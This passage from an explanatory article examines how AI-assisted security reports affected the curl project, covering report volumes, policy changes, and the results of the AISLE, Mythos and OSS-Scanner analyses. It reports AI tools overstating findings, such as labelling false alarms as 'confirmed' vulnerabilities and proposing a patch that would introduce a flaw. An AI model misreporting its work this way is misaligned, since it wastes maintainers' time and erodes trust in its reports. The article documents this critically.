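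A convincing false report also takes longer to reject than a clumsy one. In autumn 2023, someone claimed that the details of an unpublished curl vulnerability had leaked, and mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. The team quickly rejected that report. The WebSocket report took up much of a day because a maintainer who cannot find a flaw must consider whether he has overlooked it.

### From false reports to too many good ones

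Stenberg calls false or worthless AI-written reports "slop". Nobody has a reliable count of them, but the share of all reports that the team confirmed gives some idea of how report quality changed.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to end of 2023 | 415, or one every four days | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 | One every 50 hours | Below 5% | – |
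| April 2026 | One a day | 15–16% | 30% |

*Nödrop*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, gives the April 2026 figures and the rate for 2025. The share of confirmed reports had returned to its old level, but the team was receiving about four times as many reports as in the early years of the bounty.

How this changed the workload depends on how long each report takes to check, which nobody has recorded precisely. If each takes three hours, the team would spend about 525 hours a year on 175 reports at the 2025 rate, or at least 60 hours for each real vulnerability. At the April 2026 rate, it would spend about twice as long in total, 1,095 hours on 365 reports, but only 20 hours for each vulnerability if 15% were real. The total may have grown by more than this, because better reports take longer to assess, according to Stenberg's slides. The team must also fix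 each confirmed vulnerability and publish an advisory.

The team then received even more reports, about ten a day for several days in late October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. That month, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the project had received hundreds of reports in the last few months and that AI had played some part in every one. Slop had been practically gone since spring.

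Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because many describe real faults and a few describe real vulnerabilities. He still finds them much too long. He writes that in a good report, a person briefly explains the problem and then attaches the full analysis. curl's disclosure policy now asks reporters to write in their own voice and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations.

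### What ending the bounty changed

Before ending the bounty, Stenberg tried to make reporters check their own work. LWN reports that he added a form on which people had to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. The project then changed its rules several times in 2026:

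| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 January | The bounty ends, and the project moves reporting from HackerOne to GitHub |
| 1 March | Reporting returns to HackerOne, still without payment |
| 1 July to 3 August | The team stops handling reports, except from customers who pay for support |
| 26 October | Reports of low or medium severity become public on GitHub |

The first change seemed to work. Reports became less frequent, although Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted at the time that some slop still arrived through GitHub. In *curl security moves again* (2026), he later called the move to GitHub a mistake because the site lacked features the team needed. After the team returned to HackerOne in March, the number of reports rose again, but most were now good.

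The project removed the payment and changed the reporting site on the same day, just as the AI tools were improving, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the better reports. Stenberg mainly credits the tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. The bounty doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports. HackerOne's figures show that reports to curl rose sharply in 2025, while those to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, stayed flat or fell slightly.

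The project made the later changes in response to the volume of reports. OpenNET's *Проект Curl на месяц прекратит приём отчётов об уязвимостях* attributes the summer break to maintainers needing rest after four months of much heavier work. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that handling reports in public lets more people share the work, though it does not reduce the total. It also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. The project accepts this risk only for flaws below high severity, which make up over 90% of what it receives.

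### AI-assisted findings that held up

The June 2026 release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, six of which the security company AISLE had found with AI-assisted analysis. The oldest, CVE-2026-8932, dated from March 2001 and involved client certificates, files that prove to a server who is connecting. libcurl keeps connections open for reuse. If a program switched to a different certificate or private key, libcurl could reuse a connection opened with the old one, and the server would then treat the new request as coming from the wrong user.

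AISLE's finding specified which setting had to change, what libcurl would then do wrong, and who could be harmed. A maintainer can test each part by connecting with one certificate, switching to another and checking whether libcurl opens a new connection. The person who reported the WebSocket overflow never gave Stenberg anything he could test this way. SC Media doesn't describe how AISLE's researchers checked their findings before sending them, but six of them held up when the curl team examined them.

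The project has also run AI code analysers itself. @IT's *curl作者がクローズドの「Mythos」による17万8000行のコード分析結果を公開 性能をどう評価？* (2026) reports that AISLE and two other AI analysers led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months, including fixes for a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. People who knew the code could discard bad results without having to argue with an outside reporter.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

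A reporter can now ask a model for a reproducer, a short program that triggers the fault. A reproducer removes much of the doubt about whether the fault exists, but it does not show whether the fault matters to security. The curl team's experience with two scans by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, suggests that AI is much better at determining whether a fault exists than at judging its importance to security.

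In May 2026, the team received a report from a scan that Anthropic's Mythos model had run on 178,000 lines of curl code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to @IT, the team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about limitations that curl's documentation already described.

The second scan came from OSS-Scanner, a service that Anthropic offers to open-source projects. The curl team had signed up for it, and on 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

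| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner therefore correctly identified a fault in 41 of 45 cases (91%) but a vulnerability in only five. In the last case, curl's code was correct, and a maintainer who applied the scanner's proposed patch without checking it would have introduced the flaw it was meant to fix.

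The ordinary bugs made up a much larger share than in other reports earlier in 2026, when they averaged about 43%. But the project had recently become stricter about what it counted as a low-severity vulnerability, so a year earlier it might have accepted some of the 36 as vulnerabilities.

Telling a bug from a vulnerability requires knowledge of how people use the program. Stenberg complains about reports in which a model combined curl's options in a sequence that no real application is likely to use. In other cases, the bug would occur every time, so a developer would notice it at once.

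People also disagree about this boundary. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, a reporter found that a malicious server could make curl run in an endless loop. Stenberg decided that this was not a vulnerability, because it seriously affected only programs that already allowed a transfer to go on forever. The reporter disagreed. The curl team rated another flaw low severity, but CISA gave it a critical CVSS score of 9.1, then cut the score to 3.4 after Stenberg objected. The confirmed share in the project's figures therefore measures how often its maintainers agreed with reporters. The maintainers know the code best, but they also have to deal with every report they accept.

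### Who pays for the checking

In the laboratory experiments, participants who accepted a model's wrong answer lowered only their own scores. Someone who submits a model's false claim to curl loses almost nothing, but several of the few people who can fix the program may spend hours disproving it. A junior analyst at a company can also shift the work of checking to a senior one by forwarding an AI summary without reading the evidence.

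Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, a security software company. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, which would cost about $128,000, or roughly 400 times the price of the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and a company that sells a rival product has reason to choose an alarming example. Even if the review took a tenth of the time, it would still cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

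The project has a better defence against bad pull requests (proposed changes to the code). About 200 automated tests check each one, the contributor has to fix whatever fails, and no maintainer needs to look at it until it passes. No such tests can reject a written claim that curl is insecure, but requiring a reproducer shifts some of the work back to the reporter, as long as the reporter runs it.

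A change can pass the tests even if its contributor does not understand it. Stenberg suspects that some people paste in their AI agent's long explanations because they do not understand what the agent produced. In October 2026, the project limited every contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

Stenberg's record cannot show how novices in general rely on AI, because it covers only people who chose to send reports. If 100 people got the same false finding from a model and 90 of them checked it and discarded it, the maintainers would see only the other 10. The project also doesn't test its reporters' knowledge, so some who sent false reports may have been experienced people in a hurry. Because many reporters hid their use of AI, nobody can reliably compare AI-assisted reports with the rest.

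### What other projects report

Most of the evidence about curl comes from Stenberg, who helps judge the reports and also sells support for the program. He has used the workload to argue for more funding. However, the project publishes both rejected and accepted reports, so outsiders can check many of his judgements.

In April 2026, he asked on the social network Mastodon whether other open-source projects were also getting many good AI-assisted reports. People from 27 projects said yes, including the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and Ruby, as he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). He called the poll unscientific, and people with the same problem were probably more likely to answer. HackerOne's figures had shown no rise at Ruby in 2025, so some projects that escaped the flood of slop apparently still got many good AI-assisted reports later.

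Willy Tarreau, who maintains HAProxy, a program that spreads network traffic across servers, has also seen the same flaw reported several days running, according to Elektroniktidningen. Maintainers usually keep a flaw secret until they have fixed it, but Tarreau considers this pointless when anyone with a widely available tool could find and publish it the next day. Duplicates also add to the maintainers' work, because someone has to read each long report closely enough to recognise a flaw they already know about.
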